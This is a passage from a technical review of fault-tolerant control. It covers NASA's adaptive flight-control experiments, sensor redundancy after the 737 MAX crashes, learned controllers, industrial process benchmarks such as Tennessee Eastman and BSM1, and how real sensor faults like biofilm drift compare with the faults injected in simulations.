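The network gave no consistent improvement. It made the aircraft respond faster in pitch and, in one case, reduced the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30%. But Pilot B had a *pilot-induced oscillation* in roll, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft rocking from side to side. The pilots had also learned to compensate by moving the stick diagonally, which left the network less to improve.

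Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to one weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch axis. A larger weight in the roll network would have cancelled the side effect. The roll network's weight hardly changed during the formation task because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. A smaller dead zone might have solved this, but it would also have made the network react to noise.

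The final weights and handling also differed between the two pilots, even with the same simulated failure and starting weights. The adaptation learned from whatever movements the pilot made, just as a model fitted to a well-controlled plant learns only from the plant's narrow range of conditions. Differences of one point mean little with two pilots and a single rating in most conditions, but the two ratings of 7 match a measured change in the aircraft's roll response.

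Bosworth describes how NASA engineers also simulated a loss of stability by changing a multiplier on the commands to the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing. Adaptation improved the stability margins in that test, and a redesigned network later performed better in flight than the one tested in 2006.

NASA then moved to a full-size F/A-18. Test pilot James Less describes the purpose as safer flight after structural damage or a control-surface failure. The experiments compared a fixed inverse-dynamics controller with three adaptive additions of increasing complexity. The simplest had one adjustable number for pitch and one for roll, so its behaviour is easier to analyse than that of the F-15's 23-weight network.

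### Why adaptation does not fix a false reading

All these controllers adapt until the measured error is small, so they depend on the measurement being right. To see the consequence in the tank, we can add an adjustable constant c to the normal policy, so that u = −0.9y1 + c, where c falls slowly while y1 is above zero and rises slowly while it is below. This is the F-15's learning rule with only its constant input and no dead zone.

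| Fault | Mean squared deviation, no adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Heater adds 2 degrees per step too much | 4.79 | 0.79 |
| Sensor 1 reads 2 degrees high | 4.03 | 4.79 |

Adaptation fully corrects for the heater fault, because that fault shows up in the reading. It slightly increases the error from the sensor fault because, like the estimator with a disturbance state, it brings the false reading exactly to the set point, which leaves the tank 2 degrees too cold instead of 1.8.

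The flight tests are evidence that a controller can adapt to damaged actuators, but they provide hardly any evidence about damaged sensors, which is their main limit as a precedent. The F-15's main feedback signals were pitch rate, roll rate, angle of attack and lateral acceleration. Its basic flight control system had four parallel channels, whereas many plants have a single instrument for a controlled quantity.

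### Calculated airspeed and angle of attack

The software that NASA flew on the F-8 in the 1970s is closer to the sensor problem, because it checked readings against physical relations. Airliners use one such relation in service. In steady flight the lift equals the weight, so

dynamic pressure = load factor × weight / (wing area × lift coefficient)

The lift coefficient depends mainly on the angle of attack, and dynamic pressure gives the airspeed that the pilot needs. An aircraft can therefore estimate its airspeed even if ice has blocked the probes that normally measure it. The Boeing 787 displays an airspeed calculated from the angle of attack when its normal airspeed is invalid. Several Airbus aircraft types offer a Back-Up Speed Scale that uses the angle of attack to show the crew whether they are too slow or too fast.

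Errors in the measured angle of attack or the assumed weight carry over into the airspeed estimate. Suppose the lift coefficient is 0.1 × (angle of attack + 2), with the angle in degrees. If the angle-of-attack sensor reads 1 degree high, the calculated airspeed is 7% too low at a true angle of 4 degrees and 13% too low at 1 degree, an angle typical of faster flight. An error of 5% in the assumed weight changes the airspeed by about 2.5%. The same relation can give the angle of attack from a measured airspeed, but it cannot give both if both instruments have failed.

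In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's revised software compares the aircraft's two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by too much. As with the tank's two thermometers, the comparison cannot show which sensor is wrong, so the European regulator also asked for a third, calculated value.

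### Learned flight controllers

Reinforcement learning can produce a fault-tolerant flight controller without a model of each failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Dally, 2021) describes one trained with Soft Actor-Critic on a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation, a business jet that Delft University of Technology uses for research. One network controlled altitude and another controlled attitude, and their weights stayed fixed after training. In normal conditions, the normalised average error on a demanding set of manoeuvres was 2.64%.

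Dally then tested the controller on six failures, including a rudder stuck at 15 degrees, ailerons that were 70% less effective, ice, and a shift in the centre of gravity. The simulated aircraft stayed stable and completed its climbing turn in all six. The controller also tolerated biased and noisy sensor readings combined with vertical gusts. But Dally based these errors on the characteristics of the real aircraft's instruments, so they represent ordinary imperfections rather than a broken sensor.

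A newer approach gives the learner more information during training than the policy will have in use. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) simulates a floating robot with eight thrusters, which can weaken, stop working or jam open. The critic, the network that scores actions during training, received data on which thrusters had failed and how badly, while the policy received only the robot's position, orientation and speeds.

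| Policy, with four thrusters failed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained without failures | 4.8% |
| Best recurrent policy with an ordinary critic | 4.0% |
| Memoryless policy with the informed critic | 66.4% |
| Recurrent policy with the informed critic | 70.2% |
| Policy that is told the faults in use | 82.4% |

The informed critic accounts for most of the gain, and memory adds little. This probably would not hold for sensor faults. A dead thruster pushes the robot off course, and the robot's accurate position readings show the error at once, so even a memoryless policy can correct for it. If the position sensor were biased, its readings would not show the error. An informed critic could still help a policy learn to compare redundant sensors, but it could not make up for the lack of a second source of position information. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez did not test sensor faults.

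Learned controllers have also flown on full-size aircraft. In a US military research programme, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. Those flights tested air combat, not how the agents handled failed instruments.

### Certification, and what carries over to a plant

Regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. The adaptive X-15 flew for a total of roughly 13 hours after release, at about 12 minutes a flight, and had one fatal accident. Manufacturers therefore have to rely mostly on analysis of the design.

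Engineers can calculate a fixed controller's stability margin at each flight condition, but the margin of a controller that learns in flight also depends on everything that has happened since it started learning. For example, the F-15's two pilots produced different handling from the same failure. Freezing the weights after training, as Dally did, removes this dependence. However, aviation software rules expect developers to trace each part of a program to a requirement, and no single weight in a network corresponds to one.

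NASA limited these risks on the F-15 by running the network on a separate computer, while the main flight control computers enforced limits and monitored safety. A plant can copy this arrangement by keeping a conventional controller on standby and applying simple limits to valve movement, whatever the learned policy outputs. Unlike an aircraft in flight, many plants can also be shut down by an independent system with its own sensors, so the learned controller does not have to meet aviation's failure rates by itself.

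Slower responses also help. The X-15 broke up 17 seconds after its oscillation began, while a tank whose temperature is read once a minute gives a detector several minutes before the temperature has moved far. The extra time is useful only if something reveals the fault, and feedback hides the standard bias from the operator. Faults are often harder to detect in plants than in aircraft because plants have fewer duplicate instruments, less accurate models, and sensors that may go unchecked for months.

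Operators also need to prepare for taking over. After the X-15 accident, the investigators recommended a heading display in the control room so that ground controllers could check the aircraft's direction. A plant operator similarly needs a second measurement that does not come from the suspect instrument. Switching to manual control must also stop the automatic system completely. Adams had switched to manual thruster control but left the adaptive system on, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

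## Simulated fault benchmarks and what they can show

Few plant owners would let researchers break instruments on a running process, so most evidence about fault tolerance comes from shared test beds. Some are simulators, in which a controller's action changes the next reading. Others are recordings, which don't respond to a controller's actions, so researchers can use them only to evaluate a detector or an estimator.

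A recording also depends on which controller was running at the time. Feedback changes the readings that a biased sensor produces, as in the tank example, so a detector tuned on recordings made under one controller may receive very different readings under another.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

The best-known test bed is the Tennessee Eastman process, which James Downs and Ernest Vogel published in 1993 as a computer model of a real chemical process. A reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripping column make two liquid products from gases. A controller reads 41 measurements and sets 12 inputs, mostly valves. Without control, the simulated plant shuts down within about three hours. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023) demonstrates that learned controllers can run it in closed loop.

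Downs and Vogel supplied 20 numbered faults with the original Tennessee Eastman process model. In 2015, Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali added eight more and identified three that Downs and Vogel had left unexplained (*Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*).

| Fault numbers | What happens | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Sudden change in the composition, temperature or supply of a feed, or in cooling-water temperature | Process |
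| 8–12 | Feed composition, feed temperature or cooling-water temperature varies at random | Process |
| 13 | Reaction speed drifts slowly | Process |
| 14, 15 | A cooling-water valve sticks | Actuator |
| 16–18 | Steam supply or heat transfer varies | Process |
| 19 | No description | Unknown |
| 20 | An unnamed internal quantity varies | Process |
| 21–28 | Feed temperature, feed pressure or cooling-water pressure varies | Process |

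None of the 28 faults is a documented sensor fault. Twenty-five are process disturbances, two are sticking valves and one has no description. In older recordings, fault 21 is a valve held in one position, which is not a sensor fault either.

Some users of the benchmark mistake process disturbances for sensor faults. *Enhanced Fault Detection and Cause Identification Using Integrated Attention Mechanism* (2024) describes fault 3 as a failed reactor temperature sensor, but it is a step change in the temperature of feed D, as listed in *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021). A detector with a high score on these faults may be good at recognising process upsets, but the score doesn't measure how well it detects biased, drifting or stuck instruments.

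Many detection studies use recorded simulator runs instead of running the simulator themselves. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) still uses a dataset from 2000. Rieth, Amsel and colleagues published more runs in 2017 in *Additional Tennessee Eastman Process Simulation Data for Anomaly Detection Evaluation*. *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) uses a later dataset of 84,000 runs, with 500 for each of 28 faults in each of six operating modes. The plant in these recordings was under conventional control because the process is unstable without it, as *SensorSCAN* (2022) explains.

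Until 2015, the simulator's results also depended on the numerical solver. The code drew measurement noise and random disturbances from one stream of random numbers, and different solvers used up that stream at different rates. Researchers using different solvers could therefore get different disturbances from the same random fault. Bathelt and colleagues gave noise and disturbances separate streams and let users choose the random seed and scale each disturbance from 0% to 100%.

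### Wastewater plants and PC-Gym

Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1 (BSM1) simulates a wastewater plant in which bacteria remove nitrogen, and it evaluates a controller over one week. A task group of the International Water Association has spent about 20 years extending it, according to the group's book, *Benchmarking of Control Strategies for Wastewater Treatment Plants*.

One week is too short to show slow instrument faults. If fouling shifts a dissolved-oxygen sensor by 1 mg per litre in a month, it shifts it by only about 0.25 mg per litre in a week. Rosén, Jeppsson and Vanrolleghem therefore proposed a long-term version, BSM1_LT, in *Towards a common benchmark for long-term process control and monitoring performance evaluation*. It runs for a year, lets process parameters vary over time and includes sensor and actuator failures. Researchers can use it to test both fault detectors and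 closed-loop controllers.

In *Adding realism to simulated measurements and actuators*, Rosén, Rieger and colleagues generate faults with a Markov chain. Each sensor is in one of several conditions, such as working or failed, and has a fixed probability of moving to another condition at each step. Engineers can estimate these probabilities from a sensor's history.

Suppose a thermometer fails with probability 0.001 per step and recovers with probability 0.02. On average, it works for 1,000 steps and then stays faulty for 50, so it is faulty 4.8% of the time. In a plant with ten such sensors that fail independently, at least two are faulty about 8% of the time. One weakness of fixed probabilities is that they make an old thermometer no more likely to fail than a new one.

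*Fault detection in a benchmark simulation model for wastewater treatment plants* (2022) uses the same approach in BSM2-LT, a whole-plant model for evaluating monitoring algorithms. Control studies often leave such faults out. Santín, Barbu and colleagues (2019) note in *Dissolved Oxygen Control in Biological Wastewater Treatments with Non-Ideal Sensors and Actuators* that studies on the benchmark models commonly assume ideal sensors and actuators, although noise and delay are the main difficulty in controlling dissolved oxygen. In *Optimizing Control of Wastewater Treatment Plant With Reinforcement Learning*, a learned agent controlled the aeration of three BSM1 tanks and reduced the overall cost. The tests covered four weather scenarios, but apparently no sensor faults.

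*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated reactors, extraction processes and crystallisers for training learned controllers in closed loop. Users can add disturbances and constraints, and compare a policy with a predictive controller that has a model of the plant. The main features listed in the paper do not include sensor faults, but a researcher could add them with a short piece of code that corrupts the readings before the policy receives them.

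### Recordings with real or injected faults

Recordings from real equipment avoid a simulator's modelling errors, but a controller's actions cannot change what was recorded. The 3W dataset from the Brazilian oil company Petrobras combines recordings of offshore oil wells with simulated and hand-drawn examples. Its labels mark events in the wells, such as blockages and unintended valve closures. Some of the real recordings have frozen or missing readings, but the labels do not mark these as faults.

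Other datasets add artificial faults to existing readings. *Benchmark Datasets for Fault Detection and Classification in Sensor Data* contains 644 series of temperature and light readings from three sensor networks, with injected bias, drift, malfunctions and combinations of these. Institute Industrial IT's *Typical Sensor Defects Dataset* (2016) contains 12 altered copies of one set of readings, in which a temperature sensor has an offset of 1, 2 or 5 degrees, a drift, spikes or noise.

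Windmann and colleagues' framework injects faults into the inputs of forecasting models and scores their robustness. According to Brandt and colleagues, this score is the inverse of their own, which divides error under faults by error on clean data. Both measures can favour inaccurate models, as happened with the Tennessee Eastman data in the virtual-sensor benchmark.

| Test bed | Sensor faults | Can a controller act? |
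|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman simulator | None | Yes |
| Tennessee Eastman recordings | None | No |
| BSM1 | Usually none, with ideal sensors | Yes |
| BSM1_LT | Random failures over a year | Yes |
| PC-Gym | None among its main features | Yes |
| Windmann and colleagues' framework | Injected into forecasting data | No |
| 3W | Frozen and missing readings, not labelled as faults | No |
| Sensor readings with added faults | Bias, drift, spikes, noise and others | No |

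### Why a high score may mean little

Some Tennessee Eastman faults are very easy to detect. With fault 6, the loss of feed A, the plant can run for only seven hours, according to *Autoencoder-assisted Feature Ensemble Net for Incipient Faults* (2024). The recording of this fault is shorter than the others, so a classifier could recognise the fault from the length alone.

Many researchers also leave out the hardest faults. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* excludes faults 3, 9 and 15, as is common, because they cause no visible change in the data. Suppose a detector flags every faulty sample for the other 17 faults but only 5% for these three, the same as its false-alarm rate. Its average detection rate is 100% without the three faults and 86% with them.

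Excluding faults that don't show in the measurements is defensible for process disturbances, because if accurate instruments show no change, the control loops are compensating. It would be a mistake for sensor faults, because feedback can keep the readings normal while the plant has a large error, as happens with the tank's standard fault.

In the usual test runs, the fault starts after eight hours. *Process monitoring based on orthogonal locality preserving projection with maximum likelihood estimation* (2020) describes each run as 160 normal samples followed by 800 faulty ones. A clock that raised an alarm at sample 161 would detect every fault immediately, including the three invisible ones. A recurrent network can also learn to count steps if the fault starts at the same time in training and testing. Rieth and colleagues avoid this by starting faults after one hour in the training runs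 and after eight in the test runs.

These runs also contain far more faulty data than a plant would produce. A detector that always reports a fault is right for 83% of the samples. A false-alarm rate of 1% causes only one or two false alarms per run, but would cause almost five a day in a plant that takes a sample every three minutes.

Most test runs contain one fault at a time. In the earlier three-thermometer example, two biased sensors made the correlation model flag the only healthy one as faulty. Ohmura, Thürlimann and colleagues, in *Characterizing long-term wear and tear of ion-selective pH sensors*, reject two assumptions behind many such tests, at least for this type of sensor: that faults appear at different times in different sensors, and that a new sensor works almost perfectly for a long time.

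Results can also be misleading when designers train and test on the same fault generator, as Wardell did with the simulated boiler and tanks. The tank's linear rule, trained with random biases of variance 1 on sensor 1, handles a bias on that sensor much better than the untrained rule does. But a test that corrupts only sensor 1 would not show that when sensor 2 has a 2-degree bias instead, the trained rule's mean squared deviation is 1.76, more than twice the untrained rule's 0.80.

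Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, measured a similar effect in closed loop. Their method is used to decide whether a trained policy is safe to use or whether a conventional controller should run the process. They calibrated it with about 500 policies and tested it on simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process. The Tennessee Eastman simulation included disturbances, noise and sticking valves. When the test conditions matched those used for calibration, 4.4% of the approved policies were unsafe. This rose to 7.2% when the conditions shifted by 10%, and to 19.4% when they shifted by 30%. Recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. These shifts were simulated, so the gap on a real plant could be larger.

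Detection scores also don't measure what the controller does after the alarm. If sensor 2 reads 2 degrees low, a detector that flags the disagreement between the thermometers gets full credit. But if the controller then drops sensor 1, the tank's mean squared deviation rises from 0.80 to 3.98.

Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, scored diagnosis and control separately on the Tennessee Eastman simulator. A language model supervised the conventional control loops by changing set points and switching on prepared protective functions. It kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39 runs and identified the cause in all 15 runs where the conventional loops alone would have let the plant shut down. A fixed table of rules kept the plant within its limits just as often, but identified the cause in only 2 of the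 15.

A score based only on safety limits misses other differences between controllers. For example, in the 15 runs that threatened a shutdown, the language model kept one reactant feed about 19% lower than an expert-designed controller did. Alhazmi injected no sensor faults. Even if all 39 runs were independent, 39 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

### The case for simulators

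Researchers have few alternatives to simulation. Russell, Chiang and Braatz (2000), in *Tennessee Eastman Process*, say they would have preferred data from known faults in a real chemical process, but none were public for any large plant. *"Tennessee-Eastman-Process" Alarm Management Dataset* points out that simulation lets researchers repeat and vary abnormal situations without losing equipment or harming the environment, and that they know exactly which disturbances occurred. Alhazmi needed 15 shutdowns for the baseline, which a plant owner would be unlikely to accept.

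A simulator can also give every controller the same noise and fault, so any difference in the results comes from the controllers. In a real plant, the feed, the weather and the condition of the equipment change between trials.

A failure in a simulator is stronger evidence than a success. A controller that can't handle a constant sensor bias in a simulated plant where everything else works probably won't handle one in a real plant, so simulation is an easy way to reject methods. A controller that succeeds may still fail in a real plant because of conditions the simulator leaves out. Even the ranking of methods may not transfer, as the earlier comparison of 30 anomaly detectors on simulated and pilot plants suggests.

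### What a closed-loop benchmark would need

A sensor-fault benchmark for learned controllers could build on existing simulators. BSM1_LT already simulates random sensor failures and closed-loop control, and the revised Tennessee Eastman simulator can output many values without noise or delay alongside the ordinary measurements.

The benchmark should corrupt the readings sent to the controller but calculate the score from the true state. Under the tank's standard fault, the mean squared deviation of the true temperature rises about fivefold, but the mean square of the reading y1 rises only from 0.83 to 0.87, so a score based on the readings would barely reflect the fault.

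A benchmark's simulated faults should include bias, drift, stuck values and gaps of several sizes and lengths. They should start at random times and sometimes overlap or affect several sensors through a common cause. Some should be flagged and others not. The benchmark also needs long fault-free periods, because without them the score would not reflect false alarms or the accuracy that a tolerant controller gives up in normal operation. Some test faults should come from a separate generator that the controllers' designers have never seen.

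No controller can compensate for certain faults, such as a constant bias on a plant's only thermometer. Each test therefore needs two reference scores, one from an unprotected controller and one from a controller given the output of a perfect fault detector. For a 2-degree bias on sensor 1 in the two-thermometer tank, these scores are 3.78 and 1.20. The rule trained on random bias scores 1.70, achieving 81% of the possible improvement, while the rule trained with sensor dropout scores 2.40, achieving 53%. Conventional controllers with ordinary safeguards, such as voting between duplicate sensors, should be run on the same tests.

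To show with 95% confidence that a controller loses control of the plant in fewer than 1% of faults, researchers need about 300 independent fault runs without a loss of control.

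## Injected faults compared with instrument failures recorded in plants

Anyone who builds a fault benchmark has to choose the type, size, frequency and duration of every fault, and can check these choices against records of real instruments. Much of the detailed evidence comes from wastewater plants, where dirt soon affects the probes, and from networks of cheap wireless sensors.

### How often readings go wrong

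In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan (2010) counted spikes, bursts of noise and stuck readings in four wireless sensor networks. In *Adding realism to simulated sensors and actuators*, Rosén, Rieger and colleagues (2008) classified the faults of one ammonia sensor at the inlet of a Swedish wastewater plant serving about 15,000 people.

| Instruments | Record | Main faults | Readings affected |
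|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometers at 64 weather stations | 6 months, every 30 seconds | Spikes | 0.01% (over 0.07% at the worst station) |
| Light, humidity and pressure sensors on 15 island nodes | 3 months, every 5 minutes | Spikes | About 0.05% for light, less for the others |
| Thermometers on 54 nodes in an office laboratory | 5 weeks, every 30 seconds | Noisy and stuck readings | Nearly 20% |
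| Chlorophyll sensors on 9 lake buoys | Just over a day, every 10 seconds | Noisy and stuck readings | Up to 35% at the worst buoy |
| Ammonia sensor at a wastewater inlet | 286 days, every 15 minutes | Breakdown, wrong gain, calibration | 14%, 4% and 1% |

Spikes were rare. They made up 0.01% of a weather station's readings, or about one every 3.5 days. Lasting faults damaged the data far more. The laboratory's batteries ran low in the last few days of the experiment, and the thermometers gave false readings until the end. On the lake, a faulty circuit board made some readings four to five times too high. The ammonia sensor broke down 15 times, for an average of 2.6 days each time.

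Missing readings were much more common than spikes. Each of the 15 island nodes lost more than 60% of its readings on at least 18 days, and only half of the laboratory's readings reached the base station. Sensor dropout trains a policy to handle gaps like these, if the data system marks them.

Neither count includes the silent bias that does the most harm in the tank example. Sharma and colleagues left out calibration errors because a thermometer that always reads 2 degrees high still follows the normal daily pattern, and they had no reference to compare it with. *Sensor Network Data Fault Types* (Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues) gives examples of such errors lasting as long as the network. Rosén and colleagues were certain that their ammonia sensor had also drifted, shifted and stuck at times, but the inlet concentration varied too much for them to find these faults. The percentages in the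 table are therefore lower limits.

Reliability databases also miss some sensor faults. OREDA, which pools failure and maintenance reports from oil and gas companies, can supply a failure rate for a type of transmitter, but it omits any bias that nobody discovers. Calibration records, such as those that nuclear plants keep for pressure transmitters, do reveal bias, but they give only the error on the day of the check, not how it changed since the previous one.

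### How a fouled oxygen sensor drifts

Recording how a sensor's error grows as it gets dirty requires a clean reference sensor beside it. Samuelsson (2021), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Process Monitoring in Water Resource Recovery Facilities*, did this for seven months at Bromma, a large wastewater plant in Stockholm. He tested two kinds of dissolved-oxygen sensor, an optical one and an electrochemical one with a membrane, each about a metre from a reference sensor that staff cleaned roughly once a week. Six times, he let biofilm, a layer of bacteria, grow on the test sensors until both were wrong by more than 0.3 mg per litre. Even the dirty sensors had an automatic air jet that cleaned them every two hours.

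The optical sensor read too high in all six periods. Its error grew linearly for 10 to 14 days in the first three periods, and for 28 days in the next two, then grew exponentially. In four periods the error exceeded 2 to 3 mg per litre, against a set point of 4, and then fell for a while although the sensor was still dirty. The membrane sensor mostly read too low, with a smaller error that grew steadily. Linear drift therefore describes the membrane sensor's error quite well, but the optical sensor's only in the first weeks.

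Both types of sensor drifted faster in summer. The optical sensor reached an error of 0.3 mg per litre in less than a week in summer, while the membrane sensor took more than 60 days in winter, though some of that gap may be due to the type of sensor.

Samuelsson tested only one sensor of each type, so other sensors may not drift in the same direction. In two earlier one-month experiments that he cites, an optical sensor read 0.6 and 0.8 mg per litre too low. The direction matters because a sensor that reads too low makes the controller blow in too much air, which wastes energy, while one that reads too high leaves the bacteria short of oxygen.

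Cleaning a sensor suddenly returns it to the correct reading, a change that simulators often leave out. If the controller has been holding a biased reading at the set point, the reading jumps away from it by the full size of the bias. A policy or filter with memory may treat this correct reading as the fault. In the tank, a Kalman filter that has adjusted to the 2-degree bias on sensor 1 predicts a reading about 1.7 degrees higher than the first correct one. A gate that rejects 1% of healthy readings would then reject that correct reading about a quarter of the time.

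### The same drift in simulator steps

If a simulator updates the oxygen concentration once a minute, an error that grows linearly to 0.3 mg per litre in a week increases by 0.3/10,080, or about 0.00003 mg per litre, at each step. The next table converts both of Samuelsson's limits to growth per step in the same way.

| | Optical sensor, summer | Membrane sensor, winter |
|---|---|---|
| Time to an error of 0.3 mg per litre | Under 7 days | Over 60 days |
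| Drift per one-minute step (mg per litre) | At least 0.00003 | At most 0.0000035 |
| Error after 1,000 steps (mg per litre) | About 0.03 | About 0.0035 |
| Steps to an error of 0.3 mg per litre | Under 10,080 | Over 86,400 |

A policy trained in episodes of 1,000 steps would hardly encounter either drift. Ten million training steps would cover about 990 one-week runs, but only about 115 runs of 60 days. Even a one-week test, the length used in the wastewater benchmark BSM1, would end before the optical sensor's error began to grow exponentially. Reaching that phase takes 14,400 to 20,160 steps in the faster periods and more than 40,000 in the slower ones.

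A policy would not learn much about drift from long episodes alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward counts half as much after 69 steps, or just over an hour. The faster drift adds only 0.002 mg per litre in that time, so for the learning algorithm it is effectively a constant bias.

To train a controller on slow sensor drift, the designer can use short episodes and start each one at a random time since the last cleaning, with the error the sensor would have by then. A one-day episode takes 1,440 steps, so ten million steps allow almost 7,000 of them. Some episodes should include a cleaning at a random step, after which the bias disappears. Short episodes do not teach a policy with memory to recognise slow drift from its slope. That would take episodes of several days or an extra input such as the time since the last cleaning.

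### Where the usual injected faults differ from the records

In *FADED*, Smagulova and Cerpa describe a system for diagnosing faults in buildings' temperature and airflow sensors. They had few real faults to learn from, so they injected faults into six months of readings from a university building. The fastest drift they injected into the room-temperature readings was 0.25 degrees per reading, which is 3 degrees an hour if the readings are five minutes apart, as in the system's 30-minute test. By contrast, a platinum thermometer exposed to heat takes about a year to drift by several degrees. Their classifier identified 99.57% of the room-temperature cases correctly, but over half an hour a drift as slow as the thermometer's would look like a constant bias or no fault at all.

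Their scaling faults, by contrast, were milder than some in the field records. They multiplied readings by factors from 0.72 to 1.28, while bad calibrations roughly doubled the gain of the Swedish ammonia sensor. In the tank, doubling sensor 1's reading raises the mean squared deviation from 0.79 to 4.17, slightly worse than with the 2-degree bias.

The laboratory's 54 nodes had the same kind of battery and ran out of power at almost the same time. Sharma and colleagues could not use a detector that compares these sensors with each other, because it assumes that their faults are unrelated. If three thermometers are each faulty 20% of the time, all three are faulty at once 0.8% of the time if they fail independently, but 20% of the time if they always fail together.

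Neglect can also affect several instruments at once. Staff at Bromma told Samuelsson that nobody had cleaned the airflow sensors for at least ten years. When technicians cleaned four of them, the dirtiest one's reading rose from 1,300 to 1,900 cubic metres per hour at the same valve opening, so it had been reading about a third too low. The other three readings changed by 100 to 200 cubic metres per hour, some up and some down. Biofilm also grows on all the oxygen sensors in a basin at the same time, so two sensors of different types may provide a better check than two of the same type.

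Many generators start a fault with the same probability at every step. The laboratory's faults came at the end of the batteries' life, and the ammonia sensor's wrong gains began when someone calibrated it. Ohmura and colleagues found that even new pH probes may not stay accurate for long. A simulated sensor should therefore have an age and a maintenance history.

Some sensor faults depend on conditions in the process, so a fault generator that ignores the simulated state cannot reproduce them. Warm water speeds up fouling, so the oxygen sensors were least reliable in summer. Humid air made one of Bromma's airflow sensors read too high. *Sensing the Unknowns* (Attarha and Förster, 2024) lists water vapour, other gases and high temperature as sources of error in carbon dioxide sensors.

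White noise, random error that is independent from step to step, is the easiest fault to filter out. In the laboratory network, the extra noise came together with stuck readings and continued for days. Fouling can also slow a sensor down, making its reading lag behind the true value, and none of the usual formulas includes a lag. In Samuelsson's experiment, the optical sensor's response time changed clearly only once its error exceeded 1 mg per litre, and the membrane sensor's did not change noticeably at errors of up to 0.8 mg per litre.

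### Why labelled faults are scarce

Most of these comparisons use only a few instruments, because labeling a reading as faulty requires knowing the true value. *ISE-ammonium sensors in WRRFs* (2019), for example, describes a year-long field evaluation of three probes in one aeration tank. Reference instruments also have faults. In Samuelsson's third period, the membrane sensor's apparent error changed whenever staff cleaned the reference, which showed that the reference had drifted too.

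Without a reference measurement, researchers can label only the faults they can see. Sharma and colleagues labeled the weather stations' faults by visual inspection and a simple rule on how fast readings changed. This approach catches spikes but misses bias, which is even harder to see when the sensor is in a control loop, as in the tank.

Maintenance logs could fill the gap, but technicians don't write them for this purpose. At the Danish plants that Hansen and colleagues studied, some entries recorded an adjustment without naming the sensor. Samuelsson had the same trouble in a planned experiment, where people unfamiliar with it did three of the cleanings during the holidays. He could not tell whether they had cleaned only the reference sensor or the test sensor too.

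Even with a good log, people may disagree about what counts as a fault. The utility in the Danish study accepted a drift of 0.5 mg per litre in its ammonium sensors and 1 mg per litre in its nitrate sensors. Ammonium at the outlet of such plants is typically below 3 mg per litre, so a sensor within tolerance can still be wrong by more than a sixth of the true concentration. A detector that correctly flagged this error would be scored as raising a false alarm when compared with the log.

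Public data are also scarce. *Benchmark Datasets for Fault Detection and Classification in Sensor Data* cites this scarcity as the reason for creating its collection. Smagulova and Cerpa rejected several public building datasets because they focus on actuator faults and lack sensor readings for each zone. Samuelsson, however, released his oxygen data for anyone to use.

He also found an easier source of labels. A sensor is most likely to be correct just after cleaning, so maintenance records can help identify normal readings for training a detector. The jump in the reading at cleaning can supply a second label, because it measures the accumulated bias, provided that the oxygen level does not change during cleaning. Staff at Bromma clean each of its 30 oxygen sensors between once a week and once a month, which would give between 360 and 1,560 measured errors a year if someone recorded the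 exact time of each cleaning.

Deliberate disturbances can help to distinguish a sensor fault from a change in the process. The air jet that cleans an oxygen sensor briefly raises its reading without changing the rest of the basin, so an unusual rise points to the sensor. When Samuelsson pierced a sensor's membrane with a needle, its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.49 mg per litre, but the rise after the air jet often had two peaks or a dip instead of one smooth peak. In Smagulova and Cerpa's method, a technician places portable sensors in a room and changes the heating or airflow, and software compares their readings with those of the room's own sensors over 30 minutes.

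### Generators fitted to field records

Rosén and colleagues used their ammonia record to build a fault generator based on a Markov chain, described in the previous section. The chain has seven conditions: working, drifting, shifted, stuck, dead, wrong gain and being calibrated. Some of its rules reflect maintenance, such as that a drift or shift ends only with a calibration and a wrong gain can begin only after one.

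The fit uses how long each condition lasted and its share of the total time. A breakdown lasted 251 samples on average, so the chance of it ending at each step is 1/251, or 0.4%. At each step, a working sensor has a 0.07% chance of breaking down and a 0.43% chance of going into calibration. Staff calibrated or serviced the sensor 102 times in 286 days, for about an hour each time, during which its output dropped to the minimum. A policy would receive these false low readings about every three days unless the data system flagged them.

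The simulated readings look much like the real ones, and Rosén and colleagues say it is not obvious which is which. But the fit is based on little data. The wrong-gain condition is based on three episodes in 286 days, which are compatible with a true rate from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it. The probabilities of drift, shift and sticking are zero in this example because nobody could identify these faults in the record.

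The chain also makes long breakdowns too rare. Three breakdowns in the record lasted about 5, 7 and 15 days, and the other twelve must have averaged about one day. Because the chain assumes a constant chance of repair, only 0.3% of its breakdowns last 15 days or more, so about one simulated record in twenty would contain a breakdown that long. A designer could correct this by splitting the breakdown condition into a short one and a long one. The model also allows only one fault in a sensor at a time and makes every drift linear.

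Physical imitations of a fault can also be inaccurate. At another Stockholm plant, Samuelsson smeared oxygen sensors with a mixture of bearing grease and wastewater grease to imitate biofilm. The grease made both types of sensor read too low, but real biofilm later made the optical type read too high.

Attarha and Förster tested whether more realistic injected faults help a detector find real ones. They collected readings from inexpensive air sensors, some healthy and some aged, overheated or covered in soil. They trained detectors on healthy readings with injected faults and tested them on the real faulty sensors. The table gives the percentage of readings that one type of detector, a support vector machine, classified correctly.

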